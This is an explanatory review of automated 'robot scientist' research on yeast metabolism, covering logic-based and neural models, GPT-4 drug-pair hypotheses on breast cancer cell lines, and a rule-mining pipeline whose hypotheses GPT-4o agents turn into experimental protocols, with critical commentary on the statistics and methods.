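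One of the added genes, TIS11, belongs to a family that acts on RNA after the cell has copied it from a gene. The model was supposed to contain regulators that control the copying itself, but the software misclassified TIS11 as one of them because its protein has a similar structural feature. The group writes that a human biologist would have left it out, and that its inclusion "proved interesting" because it points to a possible role for RNA processing in the shift. It would take a separate experiment to tell whether RNA processing has that role.

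A 2026 review, *Virtual cells*, counts a loop as closed only if the results change the model and the changed model affects a later decision. The 2019 study meets this standard, since the second cycle's results led to the two versions of the model, and the disagreements between them determined which strains were used in the third. However, people carried the work from one program to the next, and Coutant and colleagues called the cycles semiautomated. They thought a radically better model would take hundreds or thousands of cycles.

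### Metabolite levels and the steady state

A growth curve shows little about what happens inside a cell, and very different faults can produce the same slow growth. In *High-throughput metabolomics for the design and validation of a diauxic shift model*, Brunnsåker, Reder and colleagues (2023) therefore studied metabolites. They simulated deleting each of 682 regulatory genes in M1 and M1-smart, then picked the ten available strains whose predicted growth rates after the shift differed most between the two models. The largest difference, for the gene YGR067C, was only 0.0025 per hour, and the other nine were below 0.001.

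Eve grew the ten strains and a reference strain on a small amount of glucose, so that the shift would come soon. The researchers took samples before and after it, froze them and ran them through a mass spectrometer. They used untargeted metabolomics, which records whatever the instrument can detect rather than a preset list of compounds. Of 431 signals, 215 changed across the shift. About 43 would be expected to pass the threshold by chance, so most of the changes should be real. The group could match only 24 of the 215 to yeast compounds in the KEGG database. Deleting YGR067C or another little-understood gene, TDA1, strongly disturbed the cell's metabolism, while deleting GAL11 had little effect.

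The group then checked how well each version of the model predicted which metabolites would change. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the different outcomes so that a common outcome can't dominate the score:

| Metabolite | M1 | M1-smart |
|---|---|---|
| Glutamate | 0.265 | 0.478 |
| Proline | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Histidine | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Tryptophan | 0.250 | 0.413 |
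| Leucine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Adenine | 0.000 | 0.469 |
| Guanine | 0.406 | 0.544 |
| Uracil | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Adenosine | 0.644 | 0.544 |
| Phosphoenolpyruvate | 0.507 | 0.382 |

M1-smart was better for six metabolites and worse for two. Brunnsåker and colleagues wrote that it was more accurate for every amino acid measured, but the two versions tied at zero for leucine. More importantly, random guessing between two outcomes would score about 0.5, and M1-smart beat that for only two of the ten metabolites. The researchers wrote that neither version performed very well.

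Part of the trouble lies in the kind of model. Its metabolic half uses flux balance analysis, which calculates a rate, or flux, for every reaction in the cell. The fluxes form a list, v. A table, S, records how many molecules of each metabolite each reaction makes or uses up. The method looks for the fluxes that give the fastest growth, within set limits, while satisfying the equation

S v = 0

The steady-state assumption is that the cell makes and uses each internal metabolite at the same rate. With this assumption, biologists don't have to measure the speeds of thousands of enzymes, and most of those speeds are unknown.

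If one reaction makes 10 units of glutamate a minute and two others use 6 and 4, the equation holds, because 10 − 6 − 4 = 0. It holds whether the cell contains 5 units of glutamate or 500, because the level isn't part of the calculation. A level can change only while production and consumption differ, and the equation requires them to be equal. The version of the method used for the diauxic shift repeats the calculation over successive time steps, so the glucose outside the cell can run down, but production and consumption inside the cell must still balance at every step.

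A mass spectrometer, on the other hand, measures levels. To compare the two, the group calculated a flux-sum for each metabolite, a measure of turnover equal to half the total of all flows in and out. In the example it is (10 + 6 + 4) / 2 = 10. If deleting a gene doubles the turnover of glutamate, the level of glutamate may rise, fall or stay the same, just as a bath with the tap and drain both wide open can be full or nearly empty. In his thesis, Brunnsåker concludes that the comparison works better as an overall check on a model than as a guide to particular reactions. This is a serious problem for the later work at Chalmers, because its hypotheses are about the accumulation of amino acids, and these models leave accumulation out.

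### YGR067C

In a study published in March 2026, Bjurström and colleagues investigated YGR067C, the gene at the top of the 2023 list. This time people formed the hypothesis. The gene's protein shares a structural feature with Adr1, a protein that switches on genes for respiration around the diauxic shift. Another laboratory had also found shortened versions of the protein in yeast that had evolved to live on methanol. From these findings and the 2023 data, the group proposed that YGR067C also controls respiratory genes during the shift.

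Eve's job was to grow the deletion strain and the reference strain in the same way every time. Gower explains that cultures passing through the shift are very sensitive to small differences in how an experiment begins and how people carry it out, and that the instruments measuring gene activity and metabolites add noise. Samples were taken after 12 hours, when the yeast should have been living on glucose, and after 24 hours, when it should have moved on to ethanol. Each well held only 80 microlitres, so each sample required the contents of 96 wells.

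The hypothesis was too vague to test directly, so the group tried three ways of turning it into predictions. The simplest was a list of genes and metabolites that a public database associates with respiration. The other two used models of yeast metabolism, one based on flux balance analysis and one written in formal logic. Neither model contained YGR067C, so the group simulated its loss by removing between 5 and 12 respiratory reactions at random, repeating this 500 times, and averaging the results.

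The simple list did best. At 12 hours, the deletion strain had reduced the expression of genes in several respiratory pathways. For the central one, the citric acid cycle, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance was below one in a hundred million. The models did poorly. Flux balance analysis correctly predicted the direction of change for 23% of genes at 12 hours and 19% at 24 hours, and the logical model did so for 2% at both times. Metabolomics added little evidence, because only 9 of the 85 metabolites on the list gave usable measurements.

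Gene activity differed between the strains mainly at 12 hours and hardly at all at 24, so the gene seems to act before the shift. Most of the genes that the deletion strain had turned down were for consuming ethanol, which a cell living on glucose doesn't yet need. This may be why the deletion strain grew better, since a cell that makes less respiratory protein has more resources for growth. However, the group did not measure the glucose or ethanol in the wells, and could not rule out that the two strains had simply reached different stages when sampled. A rise in the activity of ADH2, a gene for using ethanol, suggests that both had at least begun the shift by 24 hours.

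Bjurström and colleagues ended with a narrower hypothesis, that YGR067C switches on the pathways for consuming ethanol before the shift. It fits the data well because the group formed it by looking at those data, so testing it properly would take a new experiment. Eve had no part in deciding what that experiment should be.

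## Logic and language models as sources of hypotheses, 2023 to 2025

People formed the hypothesis about YGR067C, but King's group was also trying out three programs that could form hypotheses. One reasoned in formal logic, another learned from a large network of facts about yeast, and the third was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

### Repairing a model of yeast by proof

The logical model that did so badly on YGR067C came from the LGEM+ system. In *LGEM+* (2023), Gower, Korovin and colleagues converted existing models of yeast metabolism into first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts and general rules. *Genesis* (2024), the group's paper on a newer robot scientist, explains that they chose logic because many existing tools can infer new structure from a logical model, which is much harder with differential equations.

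LGEM+ has five kinds of basic statement: that a metabolite is present in some compartment of the cell, that a gene is active, that a protein is available, that an enzyme is available, and that a reaction is running. Rules connect these statements. A reaction runs if all its ingredients are present and a suitable enzyme is available, and if it runs, its products are present. To simulate a deletion strain, the program replaces the statement that the deleted gene is active with the statement that it is not.

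LGEM+ predicts growth if its rules imply that the cell has every compound it needs. A theorem prover called iProver checks this by searching for a proof from the rules. Each proof of growth lists the reactions by which the cell could make what it needs, so a biologist can check every step. The first robot scientist used the same principle on about ten reactions, whereas Yeast8, the largest source model for LGEM+, has 4,058.

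Gower and colleagues tested the system by predicting which single-gene deletions are lethal on a minimal medium, then comparing the predictions with an earlier screen of deletion strains. They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted deaths that are real) with recall (the share of real deaths that the model predicts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

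| Method and source model | Lethal deletions found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Yeast8 | 31 of 161 | 41 | 0.266 |
| Logic, iMM904 | 33 of 124 | 36 | 0.342 |
| Logic, iFF708 | 14 of 100 | 4 | 0.237 |
| Flux balance analysis, Yeast8 | 72 of 161 | 85 | 0.453 |

An earlier method that also ignored quantities had scored 0.169, though perhaps against different growth data. Flux balance analysis did much better than either method. On Yeast8, its precision was about the same as the logical model's, but it found more than twice as many of the lethal deletions.

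Gower gives three reasons in his thesis: the logical model is strict about what counts as growth, it has no quantities, and it leaves out regulation and signalling. The lack of quantities is the most convincing reason, because standard flux balance analysis also leaves out regulation, and strictness should cause false alarms, but the flux model had more of them. The logical model treats a compound as either present or absent, so any route to it is enough. Flux balance analysis also checks whether the remaining routes can supply all the compounds together, in the proportions that growth requires.

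Both methods missed more than half of the lethal deletions on Yeast8, partly because of Yeast8 itself. About 35% of its reactions have no enzyme attached, and another 13% have alternative enzymes with no gene in common, so in the logical model no single deletion can directly switch off any of these reactions.

The group generated hypotheses from the false alarms, in which the model predicts death but the real strain lives. In these cases the model probably lacks something. To find out what, the group used iProver to derive what would have to be false if the model were right and the yeast could not grow. If a certain compound would have to be absent, adding it to the model would restore growth. This is abduction again, now carried out with a general-purpose theorem prover.

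iProver produced 2,094 hypotheses from the 41 false alarms on Yeast8. The group kept the 681 that proposed only missing metabolites or only missing enzymes. Of these, 118 passed a flux balance analysis check, and 14 corrected more errors than they introduced.

Several of the 14 concern the pathway that makes arginine, and here the model may have been right. Older experiments had found that strains lacking certain arginine genes cannot make arginine, as the model predicted, although the screen recorded them as growing. Where the model was right, a hypothesis that changes it to match the screen would make it less accurate. Gower and colleagues recommended these cases for laboratory testing, but the 2023 paper reports no experiments. An extended version, *LGEM+* by Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2026), adds a method for using the model to design experiments and demonstrates it on a strain lacking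 the gene PFK2.

### Inositol and salt

Kronström, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology-based box embeddings and knowledge graphs for predicting phenotypic traits*, started from the same kind of public knowledge but used a neural network instead of proofs. They built a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact, such as a gene's role in a process or its effect on resistance to a chemical. The terms come from ontologies, which arrange concepts in hierarchies. The software represents each concept as a box in an abstract space and tries to place the box for a narrower concept inside the box for a broader one. The neural network then combines the facts linked to each gene and predicts how well yeast will grow without two given genes.

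The training data covered about 10 million gene pairs. In *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026) report accuracy as R², the share of the variation in growth that the predictions explain. R² was 0.348 without the hierarchies, 0.360 with the boxes, and 0.377 when training also penalised boxes that broke the hierarchy. The better of two simpler methods reached 0.211. The test was demanding because neither gene in a test pair appeared in any training pair. The network still left more than 60% of the variation unexplained and tended to overestimate the growth of the sickest strains.

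To extract hypotheses from the network, the group calculated how much each fact about a gene had influenced each prediction. For each pair of genes, they multiplied the score of every fact about one gene by the score of every fact about the other, then added up the products over many pairs. A high total suggests that two traits interact. People restricted the list to traits involving nutrients, which the laboratory could test. The group dropped the top two entries, which involved the cancer drug bleomycin, because of safety and laboratory constraints. The third linked the use of inositol, a nutrient that yeast builds into its membranes, with resistance to table salt.

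Brunnsåker designed the experiment. Eve grew a strain that lacks the gene INO1 and therefore cannot make its own inositol, with three levels of inositol and three of salt. The group fitted a statistical model to the AUCs, and its coefficients give these averages, in thousands:

| Inositol | No salt | 0.3 molar salt | 0.6 molar salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mM | 97.3 | 87.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.05 mM | 85.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
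| 0.25 mM | 82.7 | 86.6 | 74.8 |

The stronger salt solution cut growth by 31% at the lowest dose of inositol and by 10% at the highest. The interaction between salt and inositol was significant at the higher salt level (p = 0.027 and 0.021 for the two larger inositol doses) but not at the lower one.

Kronström and colleagues concluded that inositol had rescued the cells from salt stress, perhaps by strengthening their membranes. This is a generous reading, because much of the change comes from unstressed yeast, where extra inositol reduced growth from 97.3 to 82.7. Under strong salt it raised growth from 66.7 to 74.8, but the group published no separate test of this smaller change. They also did not add a different nutrient as a negative control, so the effect may not be specific to inositol.

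The network had predicted only that the two traits interact. The experiment showed that inositol protected the yeast against the salt, but the opposite effect would have confirmed the hypothesis equally well. The group called the result an initial proof of concept and suggested that a language model might take over the filtering and find experiments that their own filter had excluded.

### GPT-4 and pairs of drugs

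By then, King's group had also tested a language model as the source of hypotheses, using human cells instead of yeast. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for new pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a widely used breast cancer cell line, without harming MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They also asked for pairs that might be synergistic. At least one drug in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug, and both were to be affordable, easy to obtain and preferably approved in the United States.

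GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of non-cancer drugs and explained each in one sentence. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although other laboratories had tested several of the drugs individually on MCF7. GPT-4 also chose the controls, which were two pairs of standard cancer drugs expected to work and two pairs expected to have no effect.

The group scored each pair by how far it outperformed the better of its two drugs alone. This is a less strict standard than the interaction effect in the yeast experiments. Suppose that each of two drugs kills half the cells. If they act independently, together they should kill three-quarters. A pair that kills 60% gets a positive score because either drug alone kills only 50%, even though the drugs are partly counteracting each other.

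Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores on the cancer cells, and three of those beat the better pair of cancer drugs:

| Pair | Usual uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | Fungal infections; high blood pressure | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin and disulfiram | High cholesterol; alcoholism | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | Blood clots; parasitic worms | 2.49 |
| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide (control) | Cancer | 1.02 |

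The other pair of cancer drugs scored −2.59, below several of GPT-4's failures, so beating a control is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study also didn't test pairs drawn at random or chosen by experts, so it shows that GPT-4 can propose pairs that work in a dish, but not that it does so more often than chance or a pharmacologist would. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, notes that few studies compare language models with experts, and raises the concern that the models tend to reinforce existing ideas.

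For the second round, the researchers prompted GPT-4 with a summary of the results and told it that it could now use the cancer drugs from the controls. It proposed four more pairs, mostly recombining drugs that had done well against MCF7, and three of the pairs had positive scores. That is a better rate than the first round's five in 12, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance, and the best new score was only 1.81. The researchers also retested three of the successful pairs from the first round, though not the top scorer, itraconazole and atenolol. All three stayed positive.

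GPT-4 used earlier results only to the extent that the prompt included them. When the researchers asked for a third set of suggestions, one of the three was the combination of quinacrine and celecoxib, which had already failed in the first round.

GPT-4's explanations were less reliable than the drug pairs it proposed. The pair with the highest score in the study had a faulty explanation, in which GPT-4 wrote that itraconazole would damage the membranes of the cancer cells. The drug does this to fungi by blocking production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered that they do not. Newer models may well avoid this mistake.

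### The case for using both

False statements of this kind are called hallucinations, and they are one side of a trade-off that Gower describes. A logic program is precise, and anyone can trace how it reached a conclusion, but it can express only what its formal language allows. A language model can work with ordinary English, program code and formal logic, and translate between them. But nobody can trace its reasoning in the same way, its developers often don't disclose its training data, and it may hallucinate.

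Gower argues that when a model is used to choose experiments, making up facts "perhaps is not a problem", because the experiment will still show whether the resulting hypothesis holds. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues make the same argument, but insist that invented facts and inferences are unacceptable elsewhere in science. The itraconazole pair shows how this can work, and its limits, since the result supports the pair but not the reason GPT-4 gave for it.

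Another limit is statistical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory checks 100 hypotheses with a test that detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. If 50 of the hypotheses are true, it will confirm about 40 true ones and 2 or 3 false ones. If only 10 are true, it will confirm about 8 true ones and 4 or 5 false ones, so more than a third of its positive results will be wrong. A source that guesses freely therefore makes each positive result less reliable, as well as using up laboratory time.

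Logic has the opposite weakness, because its hypotheses can be clear without specifying an experiment. Gower's example is an LGEM+ hypothesis that a strain lacking the gene MET5 fails to grow because it cannot make methionine. Somebody still has to narrow this to an experiment that the robots can run, as with the caffeine hypothesis. Gower thinks this step takes creativity and suits a language model.

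The Chalmers system uses language models only after rule learning and regression have produced the hypotheses. It learns rules by inductive logic programming (ILP), which Brunnsåker had already used to study protein levels in yeast.

This arrangement keeps invented facts out of the hypotheses, but Gower's defence of invention is weaker for protocols. If a language model is wrong about how much caffeine yeast can survive, the experiment may fail even though the hypothesis is true, and the data may not show why. The group therefore had the language models write their plans in a form that other software could check against formal rules before the robots started.

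## How the system computed 1,933 hypotheses

Each of the 1,933 hypotheses pairs an amino acid with a rule that selects deletion strains sharing a property, such as low resistance to lithium. A number for each pair indicates whether those strains tend to contain more or less of the amino acid. Without using a language model, the software found the rules in public databases of yeast biology and calculated the numbers from another laboratory's published measurements.

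### Sixty thousand facts

Brunnsåker and colleagues built a database of about 60,000 facts from four public sources, which they downloaded in December 2024. The Saccharomyces Genome Database collects published findings about yeast genes, including how each deletion strain differs from normal yeast. ChEBI is an ontology of small molecules. STITCH lists interactions between proteins and chemicals. Yeast9, the successor to the Yeast8 model used in LGEM+, links genes to reactions and metabolites.

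The group wrote the facts in Datalog, a simplified relative of Prolog, which was used for the first robot scientist's logical model. A Datalog fact consists of the name of a relation and the things it relates, so `regulates(gene1, gene2, activates)` would mean that gene 1 activates gene 2. Because every fact has this form, a program can chain facts from different databases, for example to link a gene to its enzyme, the enzyme to a reaction, and the reaction to an amino acid. King's group had already translated robot scientist records into Datalog so that programs could reason about them, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

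The researchers kept only traits that their laboratory could work with, such as resistance to chemicals, the accumulation of compounds and sensitivity to environmental conditions. They also kept only facts from systematic sets of mutants. The second filter matters because the later steps treat a missing fact as false. A strain with no record of low lithium resistance counts as not having it, even if nobody tested it with lithium. Screens of a whole mutant collection leave fewer gaps than scattered studies of single genes.

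### Searching for rules

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns general rules from facts and examples. Given facts about who is whose parent and a few examples of grandparents, an ILP program can learn that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Brunnsåker writes the central requirement as

B ∧ h ⊨ E⁺

which means that the background facts B and the learned rule h must together imply the positive examples E⁺.

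The Chalmers system used ILP more loosely, because it had no single trait to explain. It treated the deleted genes as positive examples and searched for any pattern that enough of them shared, which is called frequent pattern mining. The group used an ILP program named Aleph. Srinivasan's *The Aleph Manual* lists King among the people whose advice and research helped the program's development.

Aleph starts from a bottom clause, the most specific rule that covers a given example. For a deletion strain, the clause might include low resistance to lithium, high resistance to caffeine, the lack of an enzyme that acts on glutamine, and many other conditions. Hardly any other strain meets them all, so the clause is useless as a generalisation. Aleph therefore searches shorter rules, which leave out some of the conditions and cover more strains. Brunnsåker and colleagues built the bottom clause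 from the 25 genes with the most recorded traits. A condition that applied to none of the 25 could not appear in any rule, so the method is biased towards what biologists had found in well-documented strains.

For the search, the group used a simplified version of WARMR, an algorithm that King had applied to chemical data in 2001. It starts with the shortest rules, discards those that cover too few strains, and adds another condition to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule must cover at least 20 strains. Low resistance to any chemical covers 900 strains and low resistance to lithium covers 60, so the software keeps both rules. Low resistance to lithium combined with high resistance to caffeine covers only 8, so the software discards it. It can also skip every longer rule that contains this combination, because adding a condition never increases the number of strains covered.

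The researchers decided in advance what general form the rules could take, and the software found the particular combinations of chemicals, conditions and strains. An ILP program needs a language bias, which specifies the relations a rule may contain and how they may connect. Brunnsåker explains that the group chose one that would produce rules resembling typical experimental hypotheses, which its laboratory could easily test.

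The search produced 735 rules, or logic programs, but many covered exactly the same strains as another rule. For example, if every strain recorded as sensitive to lithium was sensitive at 0.1 molar lithium chloride, a rule that mentions the concentration covers the same strains as one that does not. No measurement of those strains can show which rule is better, so the software kept the more detailed one. That left 390 rules.

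### The lithium rule, part by part

One of the 390 rules became a hypothesis about arginine and lithium. Brunnsåker and colleagues write it in a notation with these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| − Arginine | Less arginine inside the cell goes with |
| Cells(A) | cells, here called A, |
| := | that meet all of the following conditions: |
| ExhibitsPhenotype(A, Decreased Resistance, B, C) | A has lower resistance than normal yeast to some substance B under some condition C; |
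| CompoundName(B, Lithium(+1)) | B is lithium, as an ion with one positive charge; |
| Condition(C, Treatment : 0.1M Lithium Chloride) | C is treatment with 0.1 molar lithium chloride. |

Strains that resist lithium poorly at this concentration tend to contain less arginine. The system inferred that adding arginine should make yeast more resistant to lithium, but the later experiment did not support this.

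The caffeine hypothesis also has a minus sign in front of arginine, but its rule covers strains with increased resistance. Low arginine goes with high caffeine resistance, so adding arginine should make yeast less resistant. The predicted direction therefore depends on both the sign and the word "increased" or "decreased" in the rule.

### From rules to amino acid levels

The rule that Aleph found does not include the minus sign. Brunnsåker points out that such a rule only describes the strains it covers and implies nothing testable on its own. To get testable implications, the group linked the rules to the amino acid measurements in *Functional Metabolomics Describes the Yeast Biosynthetic Regulome*.

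Mülleder and colleagues had grown 4,913 deletion strains without stressors or added amino acids and obtained usable results for 4,678 of them. They measured 19 amino acids, leaving out cysteine because it oxidises quickly once the cells break open. Arginine varied most between strains, with a standard deviation of 34% of its average level, compared with about 6% for valine, threonine and isoleucine. About a third of the strains (1,519) had an amino acid profile that differed significantly from normal. For the rest, the software had only small differences to work with, and some of those must have been measurement noise.

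The software turned each rule into a column of a table, with one row for each strain. An entry was 1 if the rule covered the strain and 0 if it did not. This step, called propositionalisation, replaces a general rule containing variables with true-or-false statements about particular cases. Ordinary statistical methods can use the resulting table, which had 4,678 rows and 390 columns.

For each amino acid, a regression then predicts the level in strain i as

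ŷᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + β₃₉₀xᵢ,₃₉₀

Here xᵢⱼ is the table entry for strain i and rule j. The baseline β₀ is the predicted level for a strain that no rule covers, and the coefficient βⱼ is the amount that rule j adds or subtracts. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. With 390 overlapping columns, it would give almost every rule a coefficient, often by fitting noise. The group therefore used an elastic net, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

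Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first term is the sum of the squared errors, where yᵢ is the measured level. The other two terms penalise large coefficients, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting how strong each penalty is. The λ₁ penalty reduces weak coefficients to exactly zero. The λ₂ penalty, which Eve's ridge regression also used, tends to spread weight across rules that cover similar strains instead of giving it all to one.

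Here is a small example with five strains, two rules and invented arginine levels:

| Strain | Low lithium resistance | High acetic acid resistance | Arginine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The two strains that neither rule covers average 10. The lithium-sensitive strains average 7, so ordinary regression gives the lithium rule a coefficient of −3. It gives the acetic acid rule −1 because strain C is one unit below 10. With λ₁ = 1.6 and λ₂ = 0.4, the elastic net gives the lithium rule −1.5 and the acetic acid rule exactly 0, with a baseline of 9.2. The sum of squared errors rises from 2 to 4.3, but the penalties fall from 10.4 to 3.3, so the total is lower.

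Of the two possible hypotheses, only the one linking low lithium resistance to low arginine remains. The acetic acid hypothesis drops out, although strain C had slightly less arginine than D and E. A zero coefficient means that a link was too weak to justify its penalty, so a link may still exist. This is a weakness in how the software chooses negative controls, since it takes them from the amino acids with zero coefficients.

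The group used tenfold cross-validation, which repeats the calculation ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the strains. The software averaged the ten coefficients for each rule and amino acid, and dropped the pair if the average was zero. This standard is lenient, because a pair with a coefficient of −0.5 in one run and zero in the other nine has an average of −0.05 and still counts as a hypothesis.

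The software checked each amino acid by predicting its level in the strains left out of each run. It discarded an amino acid if the R² on those strains was negative, meaning that the rules predicted its level less accurately than guessing the average every time. Sixteen amino acids passed. Judging by the list in Brunnsåker's thesis, the three that failed were glycine, phenylalanine and tryptophan. The test was weak, because an R² of 0.01 would have been enough to pass.

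Finally, the software scaled the coefficients so that the largest had a size of 1, and used them as weights to rank the hypotheses. If it scaled the coefficients for each amino acid separately, as seems likely, the top hypothesis for every amino acid would have the same weight, however poorly the rules predict that amino acid. The weights would then help in choosing among hypotheses about arginine, but not in deciding whether to study arginine or proline.

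### What the number counts

With 390 rules and 16 amino acids, there were 6,240 possible pairs. The 1,933 hypotheses were the 31% with non-zero coefficients. On average, each rule was linked to about five amino acids, and each amino acid to about 121 rules. None of the 1,933 was a finding at this stage, because a non-zero coefficient does not establish statistical significance.

Many of the hypotheses are closely related, although Brunnsåker and colleagues call them "independent". Mülleder and colleagues found that arginine, histidine and lysine tend to vary together, and noted that yeast stores all three mainly in the same compartment. A single fault in storage could therefore produce three hypotheses. Two rules also count separately if the sets of strains they cover differ by even one strain. The 1,933 hypotheses probably contain far fewer distinct biological ideas. They also suited different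 kinds of experiment. The most common kind, which the robots tested, paired a chemical stressor with a nutrient.

The signs of the coefficients can also be misleading, because each coefficient measures what a rule adds after the regression has accounted for all the others. Suppose every lithium-sensitive strain is also sensitive to salt, and the salt rule has a coefficient of +3 and the lithium rule −1. The model then predicts that lithium-sensitive strains contain 2 units more arginine than the baseline, even though the lithium rule's coefficient is negative. Directly comparing average arginine levels in strains with and without the trait would avoid this mistake.

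### The earlier work on proteins

The group had developed the method on proteins. *Interpreting protein abundance in Saccharomyces cerevisiae through relational learning* (Brunnsåker, Kronström and colleagues, 2024) used mined rules to predict the levels of 2,292 proteins across about 4,600 deletion strains. It used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, instead of an elastic net.

The rules had a little predictive power for most proteins. The best R² was 0.335, for Ilv2, an enzyme that helps to make isoleucine and valine. Four of the five most predictable proteins were enzymes of amino acid metabolism, which is encouraging for the later work on amino acids. For the proteins that could be predicted at all, the rules compared well with a table of all the individual facts in the database.

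Combining facts into rules can improve predictions. For example, one rule covered strains with both abnormal telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes) and low accumulation of hydrogen ions. It helped to predict the level of His4, an enzyme that makes histidine, although neither trait had much predictive power alone. A linear model given the two traits as separate columns can only add their effects, but it can use the combination if rule mining supplies it as another column.

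The 2024 study gives weaker support to the hypotheses about stressors. The caffeine and lithium rules rely on facts about chemical resistance, which the group had removed from that database because they depend on the dose. Brunnsåker and colleagues also warned against inferring causes from a rule's importance in a model. They compared their findings with the literature but did not test them with new experiments.

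### Why feeding an amino acid is a different matter

The regression predicts an amino acid's level from a trait, while the experiment tests how changing the amount of the amino acid affects the trait. This reversal is justified only if the amino acid's level affects the trait, but the two may instead have a common cause.

In the data of Mülleder and colleagues, a group of deletion strains had high glutamate and proline and low histidine. Many of these strains lacked genes that help small membrane packages fuse with the vacuole, a compartment where yeast stores amino acids. The strains were also unusually sensitive to rapamycin, a drug that interferes with growth control. A regression on such strains could link low histidine to low rapamycin resistance. But a faulty vacuole may cause both, in which case feeding the yeast histidine won't protect it from rapamycin.

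The comparison also combines data from different conditions. The amino acid levels come from unstressed yeast and the resistance records from stressed yeast, so the data don't show how much arginine the lithium-sensitive strains contain when lithium is present. Deletion strains have also lived without the missing gene for many generations and, as Mülleder and colleagues caution, may have acquired further mutations that compensate for the loss. Yeast given a supplement, by contrast, has had only hours to adjust.

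The robots fed the reference strain, which had no known shortage of arginine, rather than the deletion strains that had suggested the hypotheses. Arginine might restore lithium resistance in a strain that lacks arginine without making ordinary yeast more resistant, just as vitamin C cures scurvy but does little for people who already get enough of it.

Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge another assumption, that the level of an amino acid matters rather than its flux, the rate at which cells make and use it. If flux matters instead, the system can predict the opposite of the true effect. Suppose some strains survive a stressor by rapidly converting arginine into a protective compound. Their arginine will be low, so the regression will link low arginine to high resistance, and the system will predict that adding arginine does harm. But the extra arginine might help the cells by letting them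 make more of the compound.

They also acknowledge assuming a linear relationship between the rules and the amino acid levels. For a single rule this is harmless, because a yes-or-no column has only two values and a straight line can always join two averages. For several rules, it means treating their effects as additive. The supplement may also push the amino acid far beyond the range seen in the deletion strains, and an amino acid that helps at moderate levels could be harmful at high ones. The group suggests measuring fluxes and using nonlinear models, though this would make the hypotheses harder to interpret.

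A source of hypotheses with all these weaknesses can still be useful if its hypotheses are right more often than random ones. The group's earlier work on the diauxic shift had compared chosen experiments with random ones. The 2026 study did not include randomly paired stressors and amino acids for comparison, so its results cannot show how much the rules and the regression improved the choice of pairs.

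## How language models turned a hypothesis into a robot protocol

The laboratory could test only a handful of the 1,933 hypotheses, so Brunnsåker and colleagues considered only those that pair a chemical stressor with a nutrient. For each amino acid, the software selected the hypothesis with the highest weight. A high weight means that the trait in the rule is associated with a large difference in that amino acid's level. The weight does not predict how much growth will change when the robots add the amino acid, nor does it reflect whether biologists already know the answer.

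This led to seven experiments on five amino acids, with two each on arginine and glutamate and one each on glutamine, lysine and proline. One hypothesis per amino acid would have produced only five experiments, so the stated procedure doesn't fully explain the selection. The researchers also don't explain why the other eleven amino acids with usable hypotheses weren't tested. Part of the reason may be that the robots can add only what the laboratory keeps in stock.

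One of the seven hypotheses came from the rule that strains with increased caffeine resistance tend to contain less arginine. Before the robots could test it, the system had to choose a negative control, decide on doses and write instructions.

### Choosing a negative control

The software picked the control from the amino acids whose coefficient for the same rule was zero. The average rule was linked to about five of the 16 amino acids, so the software usually had about eleven to choose from. For the caffeine experiment it chose alanine. Brunnsåker and colleagues report alanine as the control in five of the seven experiments, and leucine and valine in the other two. One of the five, the experiment on glutamate and formic acid, is uncertain because most of the labels on its figure in Brunnsåker's thesis name arginine instead.

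A zero coefficient is a statistical criterion that doesn't ensure the control is chemically comparable to the supplement. Arginine has four nitrogen atoms per molecule and alanine has one, so equal concentrations supply very different amounts of nitrogen. If extra nitrogen were the real cause of an effect, alanine would produce a weaker effect, and the difference would look specific to arginine. This may not matter much here, because the growth medium already contains plenty of nitrogen. Still, the software's criterion ignores such differences, which a biologist choosing a control by hand would probably consider.

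### What was left for GPT-4o to decide

An LLM agent is a large language model with one defined task in a larger workflow. The Chalmers system has three agents. The first writes experimental plans, the second chooses between them, and the third converts the chosen plan into a file that other software can read. All three use the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different instructions.

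The planning agent received the hypothesis and a standard text covering the biological background and the laboratory's protocols and constraints. It wrote a detailed explanation of the hypothesis and a basic plan for testing it. In *Automated Generative Experimental Design via Relational Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues call the logical rule a "scaffold" that keeps the model from making things up. The hypothesis already proposed a link between arginine and caffeine, so the model only had to find a way to test it.

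The prompt also determined much of the design. It defined "A implies B" to mean that B will follow if the experimenter brings about A, and will not follow without A. Optionally, a different intervention should also fail to produce B. A literal test of this definition would include some wells with the supplement, some without it and some with the negative control.

The doses were the main thing left to decide. The lithium rule specifies 0.1 molar lithium chloride, but the caffeine rule gives no concentration. The resulting plan used 5 mM caffeine, which was sensible because it cut the AUC by 53% on its own and still left room for growth to rise or fall clearly when the robots added arginine.

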